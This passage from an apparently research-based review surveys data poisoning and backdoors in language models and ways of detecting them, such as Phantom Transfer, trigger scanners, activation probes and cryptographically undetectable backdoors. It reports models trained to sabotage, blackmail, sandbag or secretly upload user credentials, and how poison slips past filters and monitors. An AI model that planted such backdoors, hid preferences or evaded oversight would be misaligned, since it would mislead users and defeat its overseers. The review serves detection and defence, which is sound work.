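The experiments above used models that had already finished pretraining. *Winter Soldier* poisoned the pretraining data instead. The goal was to teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt without putting the prompt-response sequence in the corpus.

When a model trains on a text, the text's *gradient* determines the direction in which the parameters move. The researchers therefore looked for other texts that would move the parameters in nearly the same direction as the secret. If g_s is the gradient of the secret and g_p that of a poisoned text, the measure is

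similarity = (g_s · g_p) / (‖g_s‖ · ‖g_p‖).

The similarity equals 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Training on texts with high similarity has part of the effect of training on the secret.

The researchers scattered such texts through the training data of models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models learned the secret even though the texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. For the largest model, which trained on 10 billion tokens, that is fewer than 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment. Larger models learned the secret better. Texts designed with a model of one size also worked on the other sizes, although the attacker had to know which tokenizer the victim would use.

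The test set a fairly low bar. The secret response was a short string of random tokens, and each token counted as learned if it was among the model's most likely predictions. When the cutoff was the top 20 of about 49,000 possible tokens, a clean model would succeed about 0.04% of the time. The odds of a clean model matching the largest poisoned model were less than 1 in 10⁵⁵, so the poison clearly had an effect. But a judge that put the wrong verdict among its 20 most likely outputs would usually still give the right one.

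These texts also look suspicious, because they are strings of disconnected words. A standard quality classifier rated all of them low quality, so an ordinary quality filter could remove all the poison. The researchers did not try to make the text readable because they designed the method to let dataset owners detect unauthorised training. They think further work could make the text harder to spot. They also leave post-training to future work.

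### Broad behaviour from narrow facts

A set of ordinary facts can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. Draganov and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which training on facts about Hitler led a model to adopt a Hitler persona. In an earlier experiment with a less harmless-looking dataset, Betley's team fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and the model became broadly misaligned.

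A plausible explanation is that the model learns what kind of speaker would produce all the examples. Suppose a famous baker is known for putting cinnamon in everything. The merchant could publish first-person answers that give the baker's home town, favourite composer and breed of dog, and never mention baking. Each answer is unremarkable and true of many people. But a model that already associates the whole set with the baker might start to answer as the baker, and so favour cinnamon.

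Draganov and colleagues tested filters on two of Betley and colleagues' datasets. A filter based on unusual word counts, tuned to the attack, caught every example in the Hitler dataset but none in the Israeli dishes dataset. A language model that had been told about the attacks caught every example in both, with almost no false alarms. This shows that a reader who knew what to look for could recognize the clues, but the task is much harder for an auditor who does not know which persona to look for.

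### The design of Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues wanted an attack that would survive filtering even if the defender knew exactly what to look for. They had a teacher model, either Gemma 3 12B or GPT-4.1, answer prompts from Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 everyday instructions. They told the teacher to feel positively about a chosen entity and to answer briefly. The four main entities were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom.

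The researchers then removed overt references to the entity. They deleted answers that matched any of about 100 word patterns, such as "Parliament" for the United Kingdom. GPT-5.1-mini rated each remaining answer three times for positive sentiment towards the entity, and the researchers dropped any answer that scored above zero even once. The remaining answers looked like data for teaching a model to be concise. For example, one answer in the pro-UK set explains an API as "A software intermediary."

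They fine-tuned other models on these answers and asked each one 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country". Models trained on answers the same teacher gave without the instruction to favour the entity almost never named it. The table gives the share of answers that named the entity when Gemma 3 was the teacher.

| Student | Poisoned training set | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|---|
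| GPT-4.1 | Filtered set, minus a random 10% | 80% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Filtered set, minus a random 10% | 78% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20,000 examples | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 20,000 examples | 96% | 12% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20,000 examples | 6% | 38% |

The attack does not require a shared base model, which is its main advance over subliminal learning through numbers. For that reason, a commenter on *Subliminal learning across models*, a post about a forerunner of the attack, proposes calling it something like "subtle generalization" and keeping the older name for traits that do not pass between different models. Phantom Transfer also worked on Gemma 3 12B and Olmo 2 13B, but the strength of its effect is hard to predict. Qwen3 learned to favour Reagan almost completely and Catholicism only slightly, while Gemma 4 showed the reverse pattern on a smaller scale. GPT-4.1 failed as a teacher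 for Stalin, perhaps because it refused to play the part. In a further test with 30 public figures, many preferences rose after training, and more rose in larger students.

The researchers also planted a backdoor in the same way. They instructed Gemma 3 to favour Reagan when rewriting the prompts and Catholicism when answering them. They then filtered out open references to both and mixed in an equal number of clean examples. Students trained on this data named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned jazz or robotics. Swapping the roles of Reagan and Catholicism worked much less well.

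### Eleven defences

Draganov and colleagues tried eleven ways of cleaning the data before training. Some were *informed*, meaning they used knowledge a real defender would not have. The informed word-count filter compared the data with clean answers from the same teacher. The informed language model was given the name of the entity, a description of how the attack works, the name of the model that wrote the data, and examples of overt references. Four of the other methods represent each example as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and look for unusual examples or clusters. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named each entity after training on the data each method left.

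| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word counts | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word counts, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language model | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Language model, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing of every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Four embedding methods (lowest to highest) | 50–72% | 64–82% | 49–76% | 30–36% |
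| Classifier trained on real poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The informed language model flagged only 1.4% of the answers in the Catholicism set and 5.8% in the UK set. A less informed version flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, so these rates are no evidence that the model found the poison. The same kinds of filter caught every example of several older attacks, so they can detect some poisoned data.

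One of the eleven defences, deleting 10% of the data at random, is really a control. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from paraphrasing and the informed language model as marginal, but this understates the effect of paraphrasing, which cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%. The classifier trained on real poison stopped the Stalin attack completely. With 50 questions, a rate near 50% has a sampling error of about 7 points, so many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, including the rise for the UK after paraphrasing. No defence worked reliably across all four entities, even among the methods that no real defender could use.

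The informed language model's failure is not very surprising, because the attackers had already given GPT-5.1-mini an explanation of the attack and used it to discard every answer it rated suspicious. The defenders then used the same model for much the same job. A stronger or different reader might do better, and Draganov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally test human reviewers.

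### How well the poison is hidden

Some of the answers do contain clues. The informed filter removed a list of forgotten party supplies from the pro-UK data because the list included "bin liners", a British term. Conmy (2026) asks in *Open distillation of hereditary traits* whether the original filters missed other associations, such as London with rain. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found faint traces of the preference that people and language models can often identify by reading the data.

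A reader may therefore be able to detect Phantom Transfer, but only by noticing a pattern across many answers. To look for such a pattern by computer, Jürß and Liò averaged the embeddings of all the answers in a dataset, subtracted the average for clean models' answers to the same prompts, and listed the 20 topics closest to the difference. When they had a clean version of the teacher, the list included a term related to the planted topic for 97% of the datasets, and wrongly pointed to another tested topic 7% of the time. Without the clean version, the figures were 57% and 11%.

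This is a real advance on filters that judge one example at a time, but Jürß and Liò tested it only on datasets in which every example was poisoned. Some rough arithmetic shows why dilution matters. Suppose k of N documents are poisoned, each one shifts the embedding by d on average, and s is the random variation between documents. The shift in the average is then d · k/N, and the random error in the average is s/√N, so

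signal / noise = (k · d) / (s · √N).

The ratio is about 224 · d/s for a fully poisoned set of 50,000 documents. For 250 poisoned documents in a billion, it is about 0.008 · d/s, or 28,000 times smaller. Records of each document's source could recover some of the signal. If all 250 came from one website and an auditor examined that site separately, the ratio would rise to about 16 · d/s. But examining sites separately would not help if the merchant had spread the documents over 250 blogs. Web pages also come without prompts, so the auditor would have no clean answers to subtract.

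### Traits that spread by accident

A developer's model may pick up an unwanted trait from another model's ordinary answers even if nobody planted it. Conmy used teacher models to answer 20,000 prompts of the kind used to fine-tune Olmo 3, then trained models from other families on the answers. One teacher, Gemma 3 27B, tends to produce despairing replies when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. The model trained on its answers did so too, though less intensely, even when Conmy first removed every answer in which a language model detected negative emotion. Removing about twice as many answers hardly helped.

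Another teacher, Qwen3.5 9B, often denies facts that the Chinese government censors. Only 4 of the 20,000 training examples touched on sensitive Chinese topics, and Conmy removed them. The student, Llama 3.2 3B, still denied about 35% of the documented facts in the test, compared with about 1% before training. Conmy mentions early follow-up work indicating that general political content in the remaining answers may have caused the denials.

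The transfer was as uneven as in Phantom Transfer. Gemma 4 31B used blackmail nearly every time in a well-known test scenario, but the behaviour did not pass to a Qwen model. In a model from Nvidia's Nemotron family, the blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the role-play prompts from the training data did not change that rate, but having a different model answer them cut it to 8.7%. Removing suspicious examples may therefore be less effective than replacing them with good ones.

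A judge could inherit a fault in the same way, through machine-written data that passes inspection. If the training records name the model that wrote the data, an auditor can start by testing that model for the same fault.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Of these experiments, only those in *Winter Soldier* put the poison into pretraining data. For that method to threaten a judge through the web, the poisoned text would have to read normally and teach a meaningful behaviour instead of random tokens. The effect would also have to survive post-training, which has not been shown. For subliminal learning to pose the same threat, it would have to work without a shared base model and far more strongly than the weak transfer seen so far.

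The main obstacle to Phantom Transfer is the amount of poison it needs. Its datasets were entirely poisoned unless otherwise stated, and when the researchers added clean examples, success depended on the poison rate. A mix of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. An attacker who had to keep the rate at 40% would need to write about 1.5 billion of the documents in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. A comment on *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* suggests that clean answers counteract the planted preference. If so, the large amount of ordinary text on the web would protect a judge against this attack, although it gave little protection against Souly and colleagues' gibberish trigger.

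The type of prompt also matters. Training on 5,000 answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, made the student name Catholicism more than half the time, while the rate stayed below 20% with answers to moderately open-ended prompts. Web pages have plenty of room for open-ended writing, so an attack on pretraining might need less poisoned data than the fine-tuning results imply, but nobody has measured this.

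The experiments with innocuous facts leave a similar gap. Tice and colleagues showed that documents about how AI systems behave can influence a model through pretraining and beyond, but those documents made up about 1% of the data and described the behaviour openly. It is unclear whether a few hundred indirect facts would have any effect among billions of other documents.

Fine-tuning data is the more immediate concern. A developer might turn an open model into a judge by training it on a few thousand examples written by a single model, and all of those examples could realistically be poisoned. The attacker would have to supply the dataset or control the model that wrote it, which is much harder than posting a comment on a blog. The attack would also depend on the developer's choice of base model, since the same data that gave Qwen3 a strong preference for Reagan barely affected Gemma 4.

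## Testing the finished judge instead of its records

An auditor who finds no poison in the training data can still test the judge itself. Testing can reveal a planted behaviour even if someone added it by changing the parameters directly, which records of the data would not show. But as with a validation set, the test can miss the behaviour because ordinary inputs hardly ever contain the trigger.

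The earlier formula also applies to tests, where a is the share of poisoned judges that pass and b is the share of clean judges that pass. A good test has a high detection rate (1 − a) and a low false-alarm rate (1 − b).

### Behavioural audits

In a behavioural audit, an auditor questions the model and looks for anything odd in its replies. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two benign versions. Petri, an automated auditor, produced about 2,100 transcripts. One of the researchers, who did not know which models were which, then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

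Without him, the audit would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. Petri's scores for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid it because many contained milder misbehaviour. These saboteurs were also relatively easy to catch, because nobody had trained them to hide and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal. A judge with the teapot backdoor may have no hidden goal to write about.

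Draganov and colleagues audited models that they had poisoned with Phantom Transfer, which hides a preference in harmless-looking answers. They used Petri, direct questions such as "Who or what is your loyalty towards?", and *pre-filling*, in which the auditor writes the first words of a reply ("My loyalty is to") and the model continues. The table shows how often GPT-5 found something suspicious in the answers from the last two methods. The steered models favour Reagan in general, and the backdoored ones favour Catholicism when Reagan comes up. Pre-filling was not available for the GPT models.

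| Model | Steered, direct questions | Steered, pre-filling | Backdoored, direct questions | Backdoored, pre-filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | – | 20% | – |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | – | 10% | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Olmo 2 13B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Clean Gemma 3 | 30% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

Direct questions flagged every steered model, but only Gemma stood out clearly among the backdoored ones. Neither Reagan nor Catholicism appeared in GPT-5's explanations of its verdicts on the backdoored models. Petri did not separate either kind of poisoned model from clean models. With Petri's standard instructions, the poisoned models of both kinds scored between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for behaviour that needs attention, and the clean model scored 6.4.

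The percentages seem to come from small samples, and the only control was a clean Gemma 3, so it is unclear how often direct questions would flag a clean GPT-4.1. A flag is also weak evidence that any one model is poisoned. If 1% of models are poisoned and a test has a 100% detection rate and a 30% false-alarm rate, a flagged model has only about a 3.3% chance of being poisoned. Direct questions might still be an easy first check for a general preference, such as a judge's preference for cinnamon.

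### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

A tester who tries phrases at random will almost never find a trigger. There are about 3.2 × 10²¹ strings of 12 letters and digits, and trying them all at a million verdicts per second would take roughly 100 million years. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search by getting the model to output its poisoned training data.

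The scanner needs only the model's files. It first gives the model the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, with no message after it, and lets the model write. Poisoned models often respond with whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings, looks for strings that recur in the output, and cuts them into candidate triggers. It then puts each candidate x in front of several ordinary prompts p and computes

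L(x) = average over p of [ γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div ]

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. L_attn is low when the model hardly draws on the candidate while it processes the prompt, which suggests that it handles the candidate separately. L_ent is low when the output becomes very predictable, and L_div is low when the model's usual answer becomes improbable. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest L sharply changes the model's behaviour.

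The test caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed phrase, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. If 1% of judges were poisoned and these results carried over to them exactly, a judge that passed the test would have about a 0.12% chance of being poisoned.

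The scanner does not always need the exact trigger. In one small Gemma model, a single token picked at random from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time on average, although some tokens were much more effective than others. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers. They also studied mainly fixed triggers, and a backdoor that responds to a topic or situation may have no recurring string to find.

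It is uncertain how well the scanner would work on a judge poisoned through the web. The researchers planted their backdoors by fine-tuning models until they had learned the examples thoroughly, but a model may memorise much less of 250 documents scattered through pretraining. The scanner's last step also needs a measure suited to the planted behaviour, such as the share of insecure code. For a judge, the obvious measure is whether adding the candidate to one answer changes the verdict. The predictability signal would probably be weaker, because a verdict of A or B is often highly predictable anyway.

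Another scanner, BAIT, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It checks whether some first token leads to an unusually predictable continuation, as it would if the model had learned to recite a fixed sentence. This would not help with a judge whose planted output is the letter A. Qin, Hua and colleagues start from a known bad action and try to find what triggers it, such as the year being 2028. That fits a judge fairly well, because an auditor can guess that the bad action is a wrong verdict. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

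### Probes on internal activations

While a model processes an input x, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*, written h(x). A *linear probe* multiplies them by fixed weights w and adds up the results to get a score, w · h(x). According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used such scores to detect when a sleeper agent's backdoor was active, even though they fitted w to examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Matsuoka reports an AUROC above 99% for this work, which means that an input with the trigger scored higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

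A probe can flag an input only when the model is run on that input, so an auditor who never tries the teapot phrase won't find it this way. The judge's owner could run the probe on every real comparison. If the probe caught every triggered input and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, and one comparison in 100,000 contained the trigger, a million comparisons would produce 10 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. But if the spice merchant put the phrase in every recipe, the true alarms would all involve the same contestant, and the owner could find them by counting alarms per contestant. The probe may also miss the backdoor, because a preference for certain recipes might not resemble a sleeper agent's misbehaviour inside the model.

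Finding an internal sign of a trigger does not necessarily show how to turn the backdoor off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features, to study models that switch from English to French or German. When the trigger was known, the features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but those that detected the trigger did not always control the language switch.

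Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the suspect model with a reference model that they assume to be clean. They train the reference to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, which probably do not include the trigger. They then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. One of their two scores is

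s(x) = Σ ( 1 − cos(h_r(x), h_s(x)) )

where h_r and h_s are the activations of the reference and the suspect, and the sum runs over the model's layers. A high score marks a prompt for a person to examine. Prompts on a subject close to the trigger also tend to score high, so the auditor does not have to include the trigger itself.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model and measured how well the top ten matched the planted behaviour, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.74, compared with about 0.02 or less for a random order. This is a strong signal, but the ranking alone can't show whether a model is backdoored, because a clean model also has a top ten. The test prompts also included a few groups that the researchers had chosen to be close to the triggers. To find the teapot backdoor, an auditor would need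 prompts that happened to include something about teapots.

This comparison could miss a backdoor that both models learned from the same web crawl, because they would react to the phrase in similar ways and the score might stay low. An auditor should therefore choose a reference model trained on different data, and would need training records to do so.

### Tests on a poisoned agent

Pallakonda and colleagues tried four tests on their SilentCall agents, which upload the user's credentials when the date falls in 2026. The most successful test examined the agents' commands rather than the model itself. A small classifier checked every command before it ran and passed the most suspicious ones to a language model, which decided whether the user's request justified them. Together they caught every upload command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, compared with 16.35% for the classifier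 alone.

This monitor defends an agent well because an upload command is visible in the output, but it would do little to protect a judge, whose corrupt verdicts look exactly like honest ones. The monitor's second stage is also an AI judge, so its owner would have to ask whether somebody had poisoned that model too.

In a second test, the researchers raised the *temperature*, the setting that makes a model's word choices more random, and watched for the upload command on requests without the trigger. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned agents produced the command in 2–4% of attempts. An agent trained only on benign examples never produced it in 12,000 attempts at the higher temperatures. The researchers recognised the command because they had written it, but a tester who raised a judge's temperature would mostly see more random verdicts and have no way to tell which ones were planted.

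The third test measured how far fine-tuning had moved the parameters away from those of the base model. For each block of parameters, the researchers compared the distribution of values before and after training, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = max over v of | F_base(v) − F_tuned(v) |

Here F(v) is the share of parameters with values no greater than v. The largest D was 0.0067 for the poisoned 4-billion-parameter agent and 0.0030 for its benign counterpart. For the 8-billion-parameter agents, it was 0.041 for the poisoned one and 0.028 for the benign one. The benign larger agent thus had a larger D than the poisoned smaller one, so no single threshold would work for both sizes. An auditor has to train a clean model with the suspect model's training recipe and compare the two, which is impossible if the developer's records are missing or false.

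Comparing a judge with its base model also misses anything already in the base. The same limit applies to *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which tries to isolate planted behaviour in the parameter changes from fine-tuning. Both approaches are much better suited to detecting a poisoned fine-tuning dataset than poisoned web pages.

The fourth test compared the agents' scores on four safety and factuality benchmarks. The scores did not separate poisoned agents from benign ones, and the poisoned agents did better on one benchmark.

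### Further clean training

A developer can try to remove a backdoor without looking for it, by training the judge on more clean data. This doesn't require knowing the trigger, but without the trigger the developer can't check whether the backdoor is gone. In the experiments described earlier, including those in *Sleeper Agents*, clean training removed some backdoors and left others in place. A developer who sees no misbehaviour after retraining has therefore learned little, because the judge probably showed none before retraining either.

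A more targeted method searches for changes to the model's activations that would produce a specified bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them. Matsuoka reports that this *latent adversarial training* improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown. A judge's developer would still have to specify the bad behaviour, and a description like "prefers the wrong recipe" fits many different behaviours.

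Further training can also reduce the evidence of a backdoor without making the backdoor less effective. Pallakonda and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward one 4-billion-parameter agent for using the upload command only on triggered requests. At a temperature of 1.5, the share of ordinary attempts containing the command fell from 2.0% to 1.0%, while the backdoor still worked on 99.7% of triggered requests. The researchers were acting as the attacker, so clean training may not have the same effect.

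### Who built the backdoors

A detection rate is most informative about future attacks when the testers did not design the backdoors they were looking for. Few of these results come from tests of that kind.

| Test | Poisoned models or commands caught | False alarms | Backdoors made by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 41 of 47 models | 0 of 13 models | 2 models, both caught |
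| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Ranking only | No rate for whole models | 4 of 8 models, top-ten scores of 0.30–0.68 |
| Direct questions (Draganov and colleagues) | 100% if steered, 0–80% if backdoored | 30% and 10% | None |
| Command monitor (Pallakonda and colleagues) | 100% of commands | 1.73% of commands | None |
| Audit with a human reviewer (Treutlein and colleagues) | 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 models | None, but the reviewer did not know which models were poisoned |

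The command monitor's 100% comes from one upload command repeated in many conversations, so it shows that the monitor is consistent more than that it works on a wide range of commands. Two outside models are too few to establish a rate for the trigger scanner, and both were built to produce the same fixed phrase as the researchers' own models.

BAIT's results can vary widely from one set of backdoors to another. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, records a perfect score of 1.00 for BAIT on a revised set of test models, at the first attempt and without any tuning. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on models they had poisoned themselves, its detection rate was between 43% and 92%, depending on the model family. Although they were comparing BAIT with their own scanner, the gap is a good reason not to apply any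 of these rates directly to a judge.

Shared test sets could make such comparisons fairer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour for other researchers to test their tools on. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models to test methods for detecting deliberate underperformance. No comparable set of poisoned judges appears to exist.

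### A backdoor that no feasible test can find

A test that caught every known backdoor could still miss others. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls training can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

Their first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to the model. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it answers as before. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model behaves differently. Secure signatures exist if *one-way functions*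 do. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography already depends on their existence. However, someone who inspects the model's inner workings might find the signature check.

The second construction withstands even that inspection, but only for certain simple models. In models that use *random Fourier features*, the training algorithm passes each input through randomly chosen waves and trains only the layer that combines the results. The attacker draws the random numbers for the waves from a distribution that looks normal but has a hidden pattern along a secret direction. Anyone who knows the direction can change the model's answer by slightly altering the input.

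The theorem says that for every efficient test T,

| P(T flags a backdoored model) − P(T flags a clean model) | ≤ ε(n)

where n measures the size of the cryptographic problem and ε(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. This holds even if the tester has all the parameters and all the training data. In the earlier notation, a and b are practically equal, so a pass tells the auditor almost nothing. The proof assumes that a problem called *continuous learning with errors* is hard. Roughly, this means that nobody can efficiently distinguish numbers with such a hidden pattern from truly random ones.

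The attacker in the second construction uses honest data and runs the training algorithm correctly, changing only the random numbers, so even a complete and accurate record of the data would not reveal the attack. Choi and colleagues' rule of deriving the random seed from the data should block this particular attack, because the developer could no longer choose the random numbers freely.

If its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out a general test that can certify any model regardless of who trained it, which matters to developers who build judges on other companies' models. It does not directly cover someone who only posts text on the web, like the merchant, who cannot add a signature check to a judge's code or choose its random numbers. Nobody seems to have shown that poisoned documents could teach a language model to verify signatures. The white-box result also concerns much simpler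 models than an AI judge.

### Combining records and tests

Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records with checks on whole datasets and audits of the finished model. An auditor testing a judge can use the records to choose which phrases to try. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-word phrases, far too many to test. An auditor with a copy of the corpus could list only the phrases that occur in a few hundred documents, mostly on pages with comment sections.

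Suppose that leaves a million phrases. The auditor could add each phrase to one of two equally good recipes and see which recipe the judge prefers. Ten comparisons per phrase would take ten million verdicts, which is a lot but feasible. If harmless phrases won half of their comparisons, about 1,000 of them would win all ten by luck, and another 20 comparisons each would rule out almost all of those.

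This search would easily find a teapot backdoor that always worked. If the backdoor worked half the time and the judge's other verdicts were split evenly, the phrase would win all ten comparisons only about 6% of the time. The auditor would then have to accept a lower score in the first round and retest many more phrases. The search would also miss a trigger that is a topic instead of a phrase, or poisoned data that never contains its trigger.

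A test can also help an auditor trace the poisoned data. If a scanner gets the judge to recite an invented contest report about the blue teapot method, the auditor can search the corpus for similar text and examine everything else from the same sites. If nothing similar turns up, the corpus may be incomplete, or someone may have changed the model after the recorded training ended. A failed search doesn't prove either explanation, because models often recite their training text inexactly and a search for exact copies could miss the source. Bullwinkel and colleagues matched leaked text to training examples by similarity for this reason.
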